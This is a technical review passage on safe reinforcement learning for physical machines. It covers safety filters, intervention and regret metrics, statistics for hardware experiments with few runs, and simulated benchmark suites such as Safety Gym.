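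This example gives the filter a more accurate model than the original one. Dalal and colleagues use the current reading as the baseline, which in effect assumes that the beam stays where it is if nothing acts on it. If the beam is at 25 degrees and its momentum will carry it to 28, their model predicts 28.6 degrees for an action of 0.9, so the filter allows the action and the beam reaches 31.6 degrees.

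Even with the right baseline, looking one decision ahead is not enough. A beam that starts at 25 degrees and receives the corrected action reaches 30 degrees while still rising at about 10 degrees per second. Full reverse voltage can't prevent it from overshooting by about a quarter of a degree. Dalal and colleagues deal with inertia by setting the filter's limit inside the real one, so that the filter starts correcting early. In one of their simulated tasks, flying a spaceship down a corridor, the margin was 5% of the corridor's width.

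With such margins, their agent never crossed a boundary in any of 10 seeds on four simulated tasks. The count covers evaluation episodes that alternated with training. It excludes the 1,000 episodes of random actions per task from which the filter learned its sensitivities. Those episodes ended whenever the object crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues expect a real machine to have suitable logs already. If it doesn't, someone has to collect them, and any violations during collection belong in the total.

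### The predictive safety filter

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a filter that looks further ahead. It lets an action through only if it can find a backup plan that begins with that action. The plan must keep the machine within its limits for N steps and end in a terminal set, a group of states from which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the beam, these could be the states near level and almost at rest. At each step, the filter solves

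$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_L - u_0 \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \;\; x_i \in \mathbb{X}, \;\; u_i \in \mathbb{U}, \;\; x_N \in \mathcal{S}^t$$

where $u_L$ is the learner's proposal, $u_i$ and $x_i$ are the planned actions and predicted states, f is the model of the machine, $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the limits on states and actions, and $\mathcal{S}^t$ is the terminal set. The machine carries out only $u_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step.

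When no plan of N steps exists, the filter searches for a plan of N − 1 steps. If the model is exact, the remainder of the previous plan is always a solution. If the filter has to keep shortening the plan, the machine eventually reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over.

With the beam at 25 degrees and steps of 0.1 seconds again, the filter allows full upward voltage at speeds up to about 29 degrees per second, because the beam can still brake one step later. At 40 degrees per second, the filter replaces full upward voltage with about 9 volts of reverse. Above 45 degrees per second, the filter has no valid plan, but a beam that began with one never reaches that state. The filter's boundary is therefore close to the point of no return.

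Because all this relies on the model, Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for model error by tightening the limits a little more for each step into the future. As an illustration, a plan for the beam might have to stay below 29.7 degrees one step ahead, 29.5 two steps ahead and 28.5 in the long run. The system then stays safe with a probability the designer chooses, provided the model's errors stay within the assumed bounds. The filter also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Schäfer and colleagues avoid this by computing a set of feasible states offline.

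### The control-barrier-function filter

A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the limits and zero at the boundary, for example h = 30 − θ for the beam's upper limit. The filter restricts how fast h may shrink, and the restriction gets tighter as h approaches zero. A motor changes a joint's angle only through its acceleration, so Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, write the condition as a limit on acceleration:

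$$\ddot\theta \le -\lambda\,\dot\theta + \frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(\theta_{\max} - \theta)$$

The designer sets the rate λ (unrelated to the λ in the linear layer) and ζ ≥ 1. The filter applies one such inequality for each limit and finds the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed.

With λ = 8 per second and ζ = 1, the right-hand side for a beam at 25 degrees is 80 minus eight times its speed. At 10 degrees per second this is zero, so the beam may not speed up. Because gravity is already slowing the beam, the filter still allows about 22 volts of upward thrust. At 20 degrees per second, it allows only about 3 volts, whereas the predictive filter would still allow all 24.

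Suppose a push then brings the beam to 40 degrees per second. The condition requires the beam to slow by 240 degrees per second every second, but the rotors and gravity together can slow it by only about 194. No action satisfies the condition, although full reverse voltage would still stop the beam in time. A violation may therefore still be avoidable when the filter finds no permitted action.

### Metrics for interventions

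An intervention is a time step at which the filter changes the learner's action. The table lists the metrics needed when a filter is used, with values for a hypothetical beam run of 1,000 steps in ten episodes.

| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Steps with a changed action ÷ all steps | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Mean size of correction | Average distance between proposed and executed action, over interventions | 0.4 |
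| Time on fallback | Steps under a fallback policy ÷ all steps | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Unsafe proposals | Proposals that would lead to a violation or past the point of no return ÷ all steps | 63 ÷ 1,000 = 6.3% |
| No safe action found | Steps at which the filter's problem has no solution ÷ all steps | 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Violations without the filter | Violations when the trained policy runs alone | in 7 of 10 episodes |

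The intervention rate is the easiest metric to log, but it doesn't measure the share of proposed actions that are unsafe, because a cautious filter also changes harmless actions and an imperfect one misses harmful ones. In the example, 60 of the 100 interventions replaced an unsafe action, the other 40 were unnecessary, and the filter missed three unsafe actions. Identifying these errors requires a model more accurate than the filter's own, so the experimenter can usually do it only in simulation.

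The intervention rate also does not predict how often the learner would violate the limit without the filter. If the filter steps in once per 500-step episode to stop the beam from crossing the limit, the rate is only 0.2%, but every episode would contain a violation without the filter. Conversely, a learner that pushes against the limit for 50 steps causes 50 interventions, all of which prevent the same violation.

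The mean correction depends on whether the average runs over interventions or over all steps (0.4 or 0.04 in the example), and also on the unit. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, argue that the size of a correction may not reflect its effect on safety. They propose measuring how much worse the outcome would have been under the proposed action than under the corrected one:

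$$\Delta\phi_t = \phi\big(f(s_t, a_t)\big) - \phi\big(f(s_t, a_t^*)\big)$$

where φ is an index that rises as the state gets more dangerous. They call this the "imaginary cost", because the learner never carries out the proposed action. In the linear example, taking φ as the pitch, the imaginary cost is 31.6 − 30 = 1.6 degrees. If the sensitivity were 1 degree per unit, the same correction of 0.4 would have prevented an excess of only 0.4 degrees.

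Time on a fallback policy matters most for methods such as SOOPER, which hand over control instead of adjusting single actions. When no safe action exists, a filter can't choose the closest one, so the experimenter should also report what it did instead. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that moves towards the action with the least predicted harm in such cases. The paper tests it on a simulated humanoid that is pushed near a region it must not enter, such as the space around a person. In episodes where the robot entered the region under every method compared, its deepest intrusion was on average about 40% smaller with this filter than without one, though it varied widely. The robot achieved this partly by giving up its balance and falling away from the region.

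### A filter on two real robots

In July 2026, Muraccioli and colleagues published tests of their barrier-function filter, Acc-CBF-QP, on a robot arm and a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. They had trained the humanoid's walking policy with a method that randomly ends episodes when the robot violates a limit, which encourages the policy to respect the limits. The policy issued 40 commands per second, and the filter checked them 400 times per second. They ran the humanoid for about a minute each with the policy alone and with two versions of the filter, and counted violations across all joints. One version keeps the motor torques as close as possible to the policy's, and the other does the same for the accelerations.

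| Violations per second on the real H1 | Policy alone | Filter, torque version | Filter, acceleration version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The fall from 10.04 to 0.80 is a reduction of 92%, but almost all of it comes from fewer torque violations. A torque limit is the easiest kind to enforce because it applies directly to the command, and clipping the command at the limit should have a similar effect. The filter did much less to limit joint velocity, which depends on how the robot responds. The torque version reduced velocity violations by about a quarter, while the acceleration version had more than the unfiltered policy. Either difference could be due to chance, because each condition has only a single rate and no measure of spread.

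In simulation, where the filter's model was nearly exact, neither version had any violations. The real robot's mass differed by more than 8 kilograms from the manufacturer's description. Muraccioli and colleagues corrected the model by hand, but not perfectly, and their estimate of outside forces lags when a foot hits the ground. Their analysis shows that if the real acceleration can differ from the planned one by up to δ, a joint that starts within its velocity limit can exceed it by up to δ/λ. On the beam, with λ = 8 per second, an error of 40 degrees per second squared would allow an excess of 5 degrees per second.

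The comparison between corrections on the H1 also depends on the unit. The acceleration version's mean correction was nearly five times the torque version's when measured in torque (12.4 against 2.6 newton-metres), but the two differed by about 1% when measured in acceleration.

Muraccioli and colleagues tested two versions of a safety filter on a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm running a publicly available policy that its developers had trained without safety constraints. The filter made no measurable difference on the policy's normal task, moving between two points 200 millimetres apart. They then gave the policy a reference posture that it had not been given in training. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and triggered the arm's emergency shutdown. With either version of the filter, there were no violations, though the test covered only this one kind of disturbance.

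A robot can avoid constraint violations and still fail its task, as happened in a simulated stress test of the H1. At an aggressive walking speed with the unfiltered policy, the robot exceeded a joint limit or collided with itself in all 200 trials, after a median of 2.6 seconds. Both versions of the filter eliminated these violations, but the robot still fell in every trial, after about 3 seconds. On uneven ground, the filter sometimes found no solution; the reported rates were about 5% for the torque version and 11% for the acceleration version. The paper does not specify whether these are percentages of steps or of trials.

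All of these experiments used policies that had already been trained, so the 92% measures safe execution and is not evidence about safe exploration. Muraccioli and colleagues leave training with the filter to future work and warn that adding it early may restrict exploration too much.

### Whether filtering costs performance

A filter that picks the closest safe action ignores the task, so a common worry is that the corrected behaviour may be safe but perform the task poorly. A policy trained without the filter can also keep proposing the same unsafe action, which the filter overrides each time, so that the machine oscillates near the limit. In *FAITH*, Zhang and colleagues found that leaving the filter out of the policy's training reduced the mean return on a simulated driving task from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe episodes from 100% to 98.4%.

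Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, reply that filtering need not cost anything in the long run, provided that the learner trains with the filter on. They prove that a policy within ε of the best possible return in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best policy that never violates the limits. The conditions are strict:

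- The filter is perfect, meaning that it changes an action if and only if that action could take the system past the point of no return.
- Every training episode starts in a state from which safety is still possible.
- The system's behaviour and the rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays on after training.

A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the learner has access to all the safe ways of doing the task, and only those. The learner experiences the filter as part of the environment, so an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind will also converge with the filter in place.

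Real filters do not meet the first condition. For example, the barrier function with λ = 8 blocks most upward voltage at 20 degrees per second, even though the beam could still stop easily. If the best behaviour passes through states that the filter forbids, the learner can never find it. Wear during training also violates the condition that the machine's behaviour stays the same. The theorem concerns only the eventual return, and Oh and colleagues leave open how quickly the learner reaches it.

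Experiments by Oh and colleagues support the result in a favourable setting. They trained a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each. One of their filters simulates the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and approves the action only if the car can reach a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no violations during training, and its final returns matched or exceeded those of an unfiltered learner and of CPO. Another filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either comparison method. Stopping is always safe for this car, which is not true of a robot in mid-stride. The violation count also excludes the fallback policy's earlier training in the simulator because, as with the linear safety layer, the count starts only when the task policy begins to learn.

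### Dependence on the filter

The theorem does not require the learner's own proposals to be safe. If the target angle is 30 degrees, a learner that always proposes full voltage and lets a perfect filter hold the beam at the limit earns the same optimal return as one that proposes the right voltage itself. Only the second is safe without the filter, but the reward does not favour it because the filter removes every bad consequence of an unsafe proposal.

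Sun and colleagues tested whether learners stayed safe with the filter switched off. Their simulated robots, including a four-legged one, trained with a filter for 200 rounds of 30,000 steps. After each round, the policy ran for 10,000 steps without it. A learner with the filter but nothing else to discourage unsafe proposals kept triggering it throughout training. Their method, S-3PO, adds a constraint that pushes the imaginary cost towards zero. With S-3PO, the filter's interventions fell almost to zero, and the policy had almost no violations with the filter off. The method assumes an exact model of the robot during training, which isn't available for a physical machine. On hardware, switching the filter off also exposes the machine to the damage the filter is meant to prevent.

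The safety of the learner's proposals matters even if the operator never plans to turn the filter off, because filters make mistakes. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000, independently of everything else. If 10% of the learner's proposals are unsafe, an unsafe action gets through about once in 10,000 steps, or every 17 minutes on a beam with steps of 0.1 seconds. If only 0.1% are unsafe, one gets through about every 28 hours.

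## What it means for a policy to converge, and how convergence is measured

A learner that always proposes a harmless action never violates a limit, but it doesn't learn its task either. Papers on safe exploration therefore report both how many violations occurred and whether the policy converged, which can mean at least four different things.

| What converges | What happens on the beam |
|---|---|
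| The return | The return per episode stops rising |
| The parameters | The numbers that define the policy stop changing |
| The policy, towards the best allowed one | The expected return approaches the highest that any policy can earn within the safety limits |
| The machine's motion | Within an episode, the beam settles at its target angle and stays there |

Any of these can happen without the others. If a policy sets the voltage to $w_1 \times w_2$ times the distance from the target, doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ changes the parameters but not the policy. If the training schedule shrinks the updates to zero, the parameters stop changing even if the policy is poor. A controller may settle at the target but take 40 seconds of a 50-second episode to get there, which leaves its return far below the best possible.

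A flat return is also weak evidence that the policy is close to the best one. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a block, Tomilin and colleagues found that three safe learning methods finished training with returns between 25 and 34. Lowering one setting, the limit on how far each update can change the policy, raised all three returns to about 81.

### A levelled-off policy that is unstable

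*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar and Prakash, 2025) gives an example in which the return levels off but the motion does not settle. A seven-joint robot arm had to pass an obstacle and hand an object to a seated person. The program learned the arm's path and its stiffness and damping at each moment. Varying the stiffness lets the arm follow its path closely when stiff and give way when it touches someone while soft. But stiffening the arm while it is off its path adds energy, as stiffening a stretched spring would, and this can make the arm oscillate.

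To prevent this, Kumar and Prakash use a known condition that guarantees stability as long as the arm touches nothing:

$$\alpha H - D(t) \preceq 0, \qquad \dot K(t) + \alpha \dot D(t) - 2\alpha K(t) \preceq 0$$

H is the inertia the arm should appear to have, D(t) its damping, K(t) its stiffness and α a positive constant. The notation ⪯ 0 means "at most zero" for motion in one direction, and means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue for motion in several. With the paper's value of α = 0.05 and constant damping, the stiffness may rise by at most 10% per second, which is 20 newtons per metre per second at the starting stiffness of 200 newtons per metre.

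Kumar and Prakash's method, C-GMS, tries only stiffness and damping schedules that meet this condition. For comparison, they lifted the restriction for the part of each motion after the arm had passed the obstacle. Learning took place in simulation, with 50 updates of 12 trial motions each. The quantity the learner minimises levelled off in both versions, but without the restriction the condition failed, the stiffness kept growing and the arm's path oscillated. They also ran final policies on the real arm and report unstable motion from the unrestricted one.

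The learning curve looked fine because the objective mostly measures tracking error near the point where the arm passes the obstacle. The weight on tracking error has a coefficient of 50,000 there, against a baseline of 0.2, so later oscillation barely affects the total. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. Failing the condition does not prove instability, because the condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, and a schedule that fails it with α = 0.05 might pass with another value. The oscillation is stronger evidence of instability.

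### Measures of learning

The following measures cover different parts of the learning process:

- **Time to threshold** is the number of training steps until the average return passes a chosen value and stays above it.
- **Final return** is the average return at the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues average over 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy or, in another analysis, over the last 10% of the learning curve.
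- **Simple regret** is the gap in expected return between the best allowed policy and the final one.
- **Cumulative regret** is the same gap summed over all training episodes.
- **Largest drop** is the biggest fall in return from an earlier high point, $\max_{m<n}\,[J_r(\pi_m) - J_r(\pi_n)]$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode n. Final return doesn't show such a drop if the policy later recovers.
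- **Tracking error** is usually the root mean square of the distance from the target, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_t(\theta_t - \theta_{\text{target}})^2}$.
- **Spread between seeds** is how much any of these measures varies when the experimenter repeats the training.

Time to threshold should be measured in steps, not episodes, because episodes can differ greatly in length. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one agent that explores a maze for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that finds the goal in 100. By the second episode, the first agent may seem to have learned much faster, although it has had about a hundred times as much experience. On a physical machine, the extra steps also cause extra wear.

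A steady offset and an oscillation can have the same tracking error. A beam that rests 2 degrees below its target and one that swings 2.8 degrees to either side of it both have a tracking error of 2 degrees. The experimenter can show whether the motion settles by reporting the settling time, after which the beam stays within, say, 1 degree of the target. Neither of these beams has a settling time, because neither stays that close. Kumar and Prakash report tracking errors for five other motions on the real arm, ranging from about 2 to 30 millimetres along each axis. These errors show how accurate the arm was, but not whether the remaining error was shrinking.

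### Simple and cumulative regret

In symbols, with $\pi^*$ for the best allowed policy, $\hat\pi$ for the final one and N for the number of training episodes,

$$\text{simple regret} = J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\hat\pi), \qquad R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big)$$

Suppose that the best allowed policy earns 100 per episode, and that two hypothetical runs last 100 episodes each. Run A earns 50 per episode for the first 10 episodes and 95 after that. Run B earns 80 for the first 60 episodes and 98 after that. (These are new runs, unrelated to the violation counts earlier.)

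| Measure | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 95 | 98 |
| Simple regret | 5 | 2 |
| Average return | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Cumulative regret | 10 × 50 + 90 × 5 = 950 | 60 × 20 + 40 × 2 = 1,280 |
| First episode with a return of at least 75 | 11 | 1 |
| First episode with a return of at least 90 | 11 | 61 |
| First episode with a return of at least 97 | never | 61 |

Run B has the better final policy, but run A lost less return during training. Simple regret is the more useful measure if the machine is trained before it is deployed, and cumulative regret is more useful if it has to work while it learns. The ranking by cumulative regret depends on when the experiment ends. If both runs continued unchanged, each would have a cumulative regret of 1,500 after 210 episodes, and run B's would be lower from then on. The ranking by time to threshold depends on which threshold is chosen.

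Patterson and colleagues summarise a learning curve by its average, which they call the return rate. It ranks methods in the same order as cumulative regret, which is N times the gap between the optimum and the average return. The average is easier to report because it does not require the optimum, which is unknown for most physical machines. Tomilin and colleagues divide the average by the best final return among the constrained methods they compared. On their simulated tasks, a penalty method called P3O had the highest average on this scale, 0.59, against 0.51 and 0.48 for two Lagrangian methods. But P3O had the highest cumulative violation on all but one of the tasks, so ranking by learning speed alone would put the least safe of the three first.

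Regret can be misleading when a run violates its constraints, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best allowed one and so have negative regret. For example, if the best allowed policy earns 100 per episode, a run that earns 110 unsafely for 50 episodes and 90 safely for another 50 has a cumulative regret of zero. Regret is therefore meaningful only alongside a record of constraint violations.

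### What a sublinear regret bound says

Theorists often prove that cumulative regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average regret per episode, R(N)/N, then approaches zero. If runs A and B continue unchanged, their regret is not sublinear, because it keeps growing by 5 per episode in run A and 2 in run B. Their returns have levelled off below the return of the best allowed policy.

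Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a sublinear bound for SOOPER, an algorithm that starts with a cautious policy assumed to be safe. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the cautious policy took over. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy controls the machine for the rest of the episode. Between episodes, SOOPER updates its model of the machine and uses it to plan a better policy. Under assumptions about the machine, the noise and the cautious policy, the following holds with high probability:

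$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi_c^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right), \qquad J_c(\bar\pi_n) \le d \;\text{ for every } n$$

Here $\pi_c^*$ is the best allowed policy, and $\bar\pi_n$ is the policy the machine carries out in episode n, including any takeover by the cautious policy. An episode that the cautious policy mostly controls therefore still counts, with whatever return it earned. The symbol $\mathcal{O}$ means "at most some constant times", and Γ is the most anyone could learn about the machine's behaviour from roughly N log N observations. Γ is larger for machines with more complicated behaviour.

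The proof splits each episode's regret into the loss from planning with an imperfect model and the loss from switching to the cautious policy when the best allowed policy would have been safe. Both losses shrink as the model becomes more accurate.

If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total regret and halve the bound on average regret. But Γ grows with the amount of data, and the bound on total regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. Even if Γ were the natural logarithm of N log N, the bound on average regret would rise for about the first 500 episodes, and at 10,000 episodes it would be only about 12% lower than at 100. The theorem is therefore of very little use for predicting how good a policy will be after a few dozen episodes, which may be all that a hardware experiment can run. That evidence has to come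 from experiments, such as the race-car test in which Wendl and colleagues report roughly twice the return of the starting policy.

Sublinear regret does not rule out sudden drops in return either. Suppose a learner earns the optimal return in every episode except numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it falls 50 short. Its cumulative regret is 500 after 100 episodes and 5,000 after 10,000, so its average regret per episode falls from 5 to 0.5. The drops become rarer, but they continue indefinitely at the same size.

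The bound rules out settling permanently on a policy worse than the best allowed one. According to Wendl and colleagues, earlier methods with guarantees of both safety and optimality typically explored without regard to reward before starting the task. Such methods can guarantee a small simple regret, but their performance during exploration can be arbitrarily poor.

### Levelling off early inside a safe set

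Safety requirements can cause the return to level off too early. A cautious learner uses only policies that it can show to be safe under every model of the machine that fits its data. These policies make up its safe set. Early in training, the learner has little data and the safe set is small, so the set may not contain the best allowed policy.

Suppose the beam carries a camera that can read one of two markers. Holding the beam at 8 degrees reads the near marker and earns 80 per episode, holding it at 25 degrees reads the far marker and earns 100, and any other angle earns 60. The limit is 30 degrees, and so far the beam has been no higher than 10 degrees. When the learner aims for a new angle, it allows for an overshoot of 2 degrees, plus half a degree for every degree beyond the highest angle visited. It can aim no higher than 22 degrees, because 22 + 2 + 6 = 30.

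A learner that always picks the safe policy with the highest predicted return will stay at 8 degrees. It never gathers data at higher angles, so its safe set never grows. Its return stays at 80, it has no violations, and it never finds the far marker. If it ran one episode at 22 degrees, its return for that episode would be 20 lower than at 8 degrees. But the new data would let it aim as high as 26 degrees, because 26 + 2 + 2 = 30. It could then move to 25 degrees and get a return 20 higher in every later episode.

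The remedy is safe-set expansion, in which the learner deliberately collects data that will enlarge the set, even where it expects a low return. SOOPER does this by adding a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a bonus is hard to tune because the learner may explore too much or stop too soon. Their algorithm, SBSRL, instead requires every training policy to visit states whose total uncertainty reaches a specified minimum. If the policy with the highest predicted return already meets this minimum, the requirement has no effect. In a simulated pendulum task, SBSRL approached the optimum faster than two versions of an earlier method that only explored for the first three or five episodes.

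Expansion cannot reach every safe policy. A legged robot might be safe when walking and when running but fall at the speeds in between, so no series of small, safe changes would lead from one gait to the other. Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee a near-optimal result only among policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies, with a small safety margin. If walking is the starting gait, the best walking policy has no regret compared with the reachable policies but may have a large regret compared with the best allowed policy. A paper that reports regret should state which comparison it makes.

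Several checks can reveal whether a safe set has stopped learning early:

- **Compare with a known optimum.** In a simulator, the experimenter can compute a good safe policy with full knowledge of the machine. If the learner levels off well below it, something is holding the learner back.
- **Start from a different safe policy.** On the beam, a learner with initial data up to 22 degrees would find the far marker, while one with data up to 10 degrees would not. A final return that depends on the starting policy suggests that the safe set never grew enough.
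- **Explore after the return has levelled off.** The experimenter can run a few episodes with the safe policies that would provide the most new information, then let the learner continue. If the return rises, it had levelled off too early.
- **Look for unused budget.** On the hardest level of a simulated walking task, Tomilin and colleagues found that agents trained directly were overly cautious and left part of their cost budget unused. Agents that started from an unconstrained policy made better use of it. However, on another task, starting this way led all but one of the methods to exceed the budget, so this comparison belongs in a simulator.

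A low rate of fallback takeovers does not reliably show that the safe set is large enough. The learner at 8 degrees would never trigger a fallback because it never tries anything that might be unsafe.

### Reporting a few runs on hardware

Two runs of the same algorithm can differ a great deal, because the initial parameters are random and each agent learns from the data its own actions produce. In simulation, the remedy is to run more seeds. Tomilin and colleagues measured the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score. Averaged over their tasks and methods, it was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. They settled on ten seeds.

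Hardware experiments often use fewer seeds. Wendl and colleagues used five on their race car and Vignola and colleagues used three, and both report the mean with its standard error. If results are normally distributed, a 95% interval is 2.8 times as wide as a band of one standard error on each side of the mean for five seeds, and 4.3 times as wide for three. With three seeds, the one-standard-error band contains the true mean only about 58% of the time.

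Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend bootstrap confidence intervals for benchmark scores. The analyst resamples the existing runs with replacement, computes the average score, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these averages forms the interval. In the stratified version, the analyst resamples each task's runs separately. Later work such as *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) uses this method and notes that it reduces the number of runs needed per task when there are many tasks.

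A laboratory with one device and one task doesn't get this advantage. Agarwal and colleagues found that their intervals worked well with as few as ten runs per task but were too narrow with three, and that bootstrapping is less useful for a single task with few runs. For example, if three runs have final returns of 93, 95 and 97, no bootstrap average can fall outside 93 to 97, whereas the standard interval for normally distributed data runs from about 90 to 100.

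With so few runs, the range from the worst to the best is a useful interval for the true median. It misses the median only if every run falls on the same side. For independent runs, the chance of that is 25% with three runs, about 6% with five and about 3% with six. Six runs are therefore enough for a 95% confidence interval that doesn't assume a particular distribution. The interval covers variation between repeated training runs on the same device, but not variation between devices.

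To summarise several runs, Agarwal and colleagues favour the interquartile mean, partly because it needs fewer runs than the median for a precise estimate. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it because a few outliers can dominate an ordinary mean. But the interquartile mean can leave out a failed run, just as it can leave out an unsafe seed. If five runs on the beam end with returns of 96, 95, 94, 93 and 20, dropping the best and worst gives 94, while the ordinary mean is 79.6. Patterson and colleagues advise caution in dropping outliers because researchers usually have no prior knowledge to justify it. With five runs, a paper can plot every learning curve and also report the interquartile mean.

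The experimenter should also decide before training when each run will end and how many runs there will be, because otherwise random variation can be mistaken for convergence. Suppose a policy's true return stays at 90, and each evaluation has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 20 evaluations will average about 99, so an experimenter who stops at a high point will report a much better policy than she has.

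A rule that ends training when the return stops changing can also fail. If training stops after 20 unchanged episodes, run B ends at episode 20 with a return of 80 and never reaches 98. A fixed number of steps avoids both problems, but the number may be too small. SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, bases stopping on the learner's remaining uncertainty. Before training, the experimenter chooses how far the final policy may fall below the best reachable one. Training then stops when no policy in the safe set would visit enough uncertain states to matter at that tolerance. On the beam with two markers, such a rule would keep the learner exploring as long as the angles above 10 degrees remained uncertain enough to matter.

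## Simulated benchmark suites and what they leave out

A laboratory with one beam can do only a few training runs, too few to compare many algorithms. Researchers therefore make most comparisons in simulation, on shared sets of tasks called benchmark suites.

A benchmark for safe exploration must specify the tasks, the cost signals that record unsafe events, the training allowance (how many steps each algorithm gets), the metrics, and a rule for comparing results. Changing any of these can change which algorithm wins. Suppose one algorithm on the beam finishes training with a return of 90 and three violations per episode, and another finishes with a return of 70 and one violation. If the budget is two violations per episode, the second wins because the first exceeds it. If the budget is five, both qualify and the first wins on return. But if the first learns slowly, halving the training allowance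 could put the second ahead again.

### Safety Gym

In 2019, papers on safe exploration used different tasks and evaluation procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym to provide a common standard. Its three simulated robots are Point, which turns and moves on a flat floor; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can be set to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals. The dangers include circles on the floor that the robot must not enter, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins.

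Every combination of robot and task comes in one version without constraints and two with constraints, the second with more dangers than the first. This gives 18 constrained environments, plus nine unconstrained ones for checking that an algorithm can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random at the start of each episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a safe route.

The experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, and trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. A Point robot that exactly met the limit throughout training would therefore take 250,000 unsafe steps.

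Under the main comparison rule, any agent that breaks the constraint ranks below any agent that satisfies it, whatever their returns. Among agents that satisfy it after equal training, one dominates another if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The table shows the original results, averaged over the 18 environments with three seeds each. All values are relative to PPO trained without a constraint, and "violation" is how far the final policy's cost exceeds the budget.

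| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

CPO earned more than three times the return of PPO-Lagrangian, but its excess over the budget was 59% of that of an algorithm that ignored safety. Under the rule, CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods. Their violations are not exactly zero either, so the rule needs a tolerance. Ray and colleagues accept an average violation within noise of zero. One Lagrangian method has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, so neither dominates.

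The averages obscure the failure of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on the Doggo tasks, which use a four-legged robot. Their returns were 0.0 and 0.054, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk. Their violation was low there probably in part because the robot hardly went anywhere. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Ray and colleagues warned at the time that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and that better results might be possible.

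### Disturbances, known physics and more robots

Safety Gym tests whether an agent can avoid obstacles, but its simulated robots respond perfectly and without delay. In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the real-world RL suite, which adds difficulties such as delays, noise and altered physical properties to existing simulated tasks, including walking and balancing a pole on a cart. When they combined several of these difficulties, two leading algorithms of the time failed quickly, even at mild settings. Their main experiments generally score the learning policy itself, because a real system has no separate copy for evaluation.

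*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) compares reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering, which usually start from a machine's equations of motion. The suite simulates a pole on a cart and two drones, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. It supplies the equations to any algorithm that can use them, and the experimenter can deliberately introduce errors into the equations.

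In one comparison, a controller called GP-MPC planned ahead with a model whose physical parameters were initially 150% too high, and corrected the model from data. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data that two standard learning algorithms needed. On the cart and pole, it also needed far fewer training examples to minimise constraint violations than PPO with the linear safety layer of Dalal and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues attribute the data advantage largely to the initial model, which was reasonable despite its errors.

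They also tested how well controllers handle conditions absent from training. A learner trained against an adversary that disturbed its motor commands was robust to noise in those commands, but less robust to changes in pole length. Training a policy on simulated disturbances therefore doesn't necessarily prepare it for disturbances the simulator leaves out.

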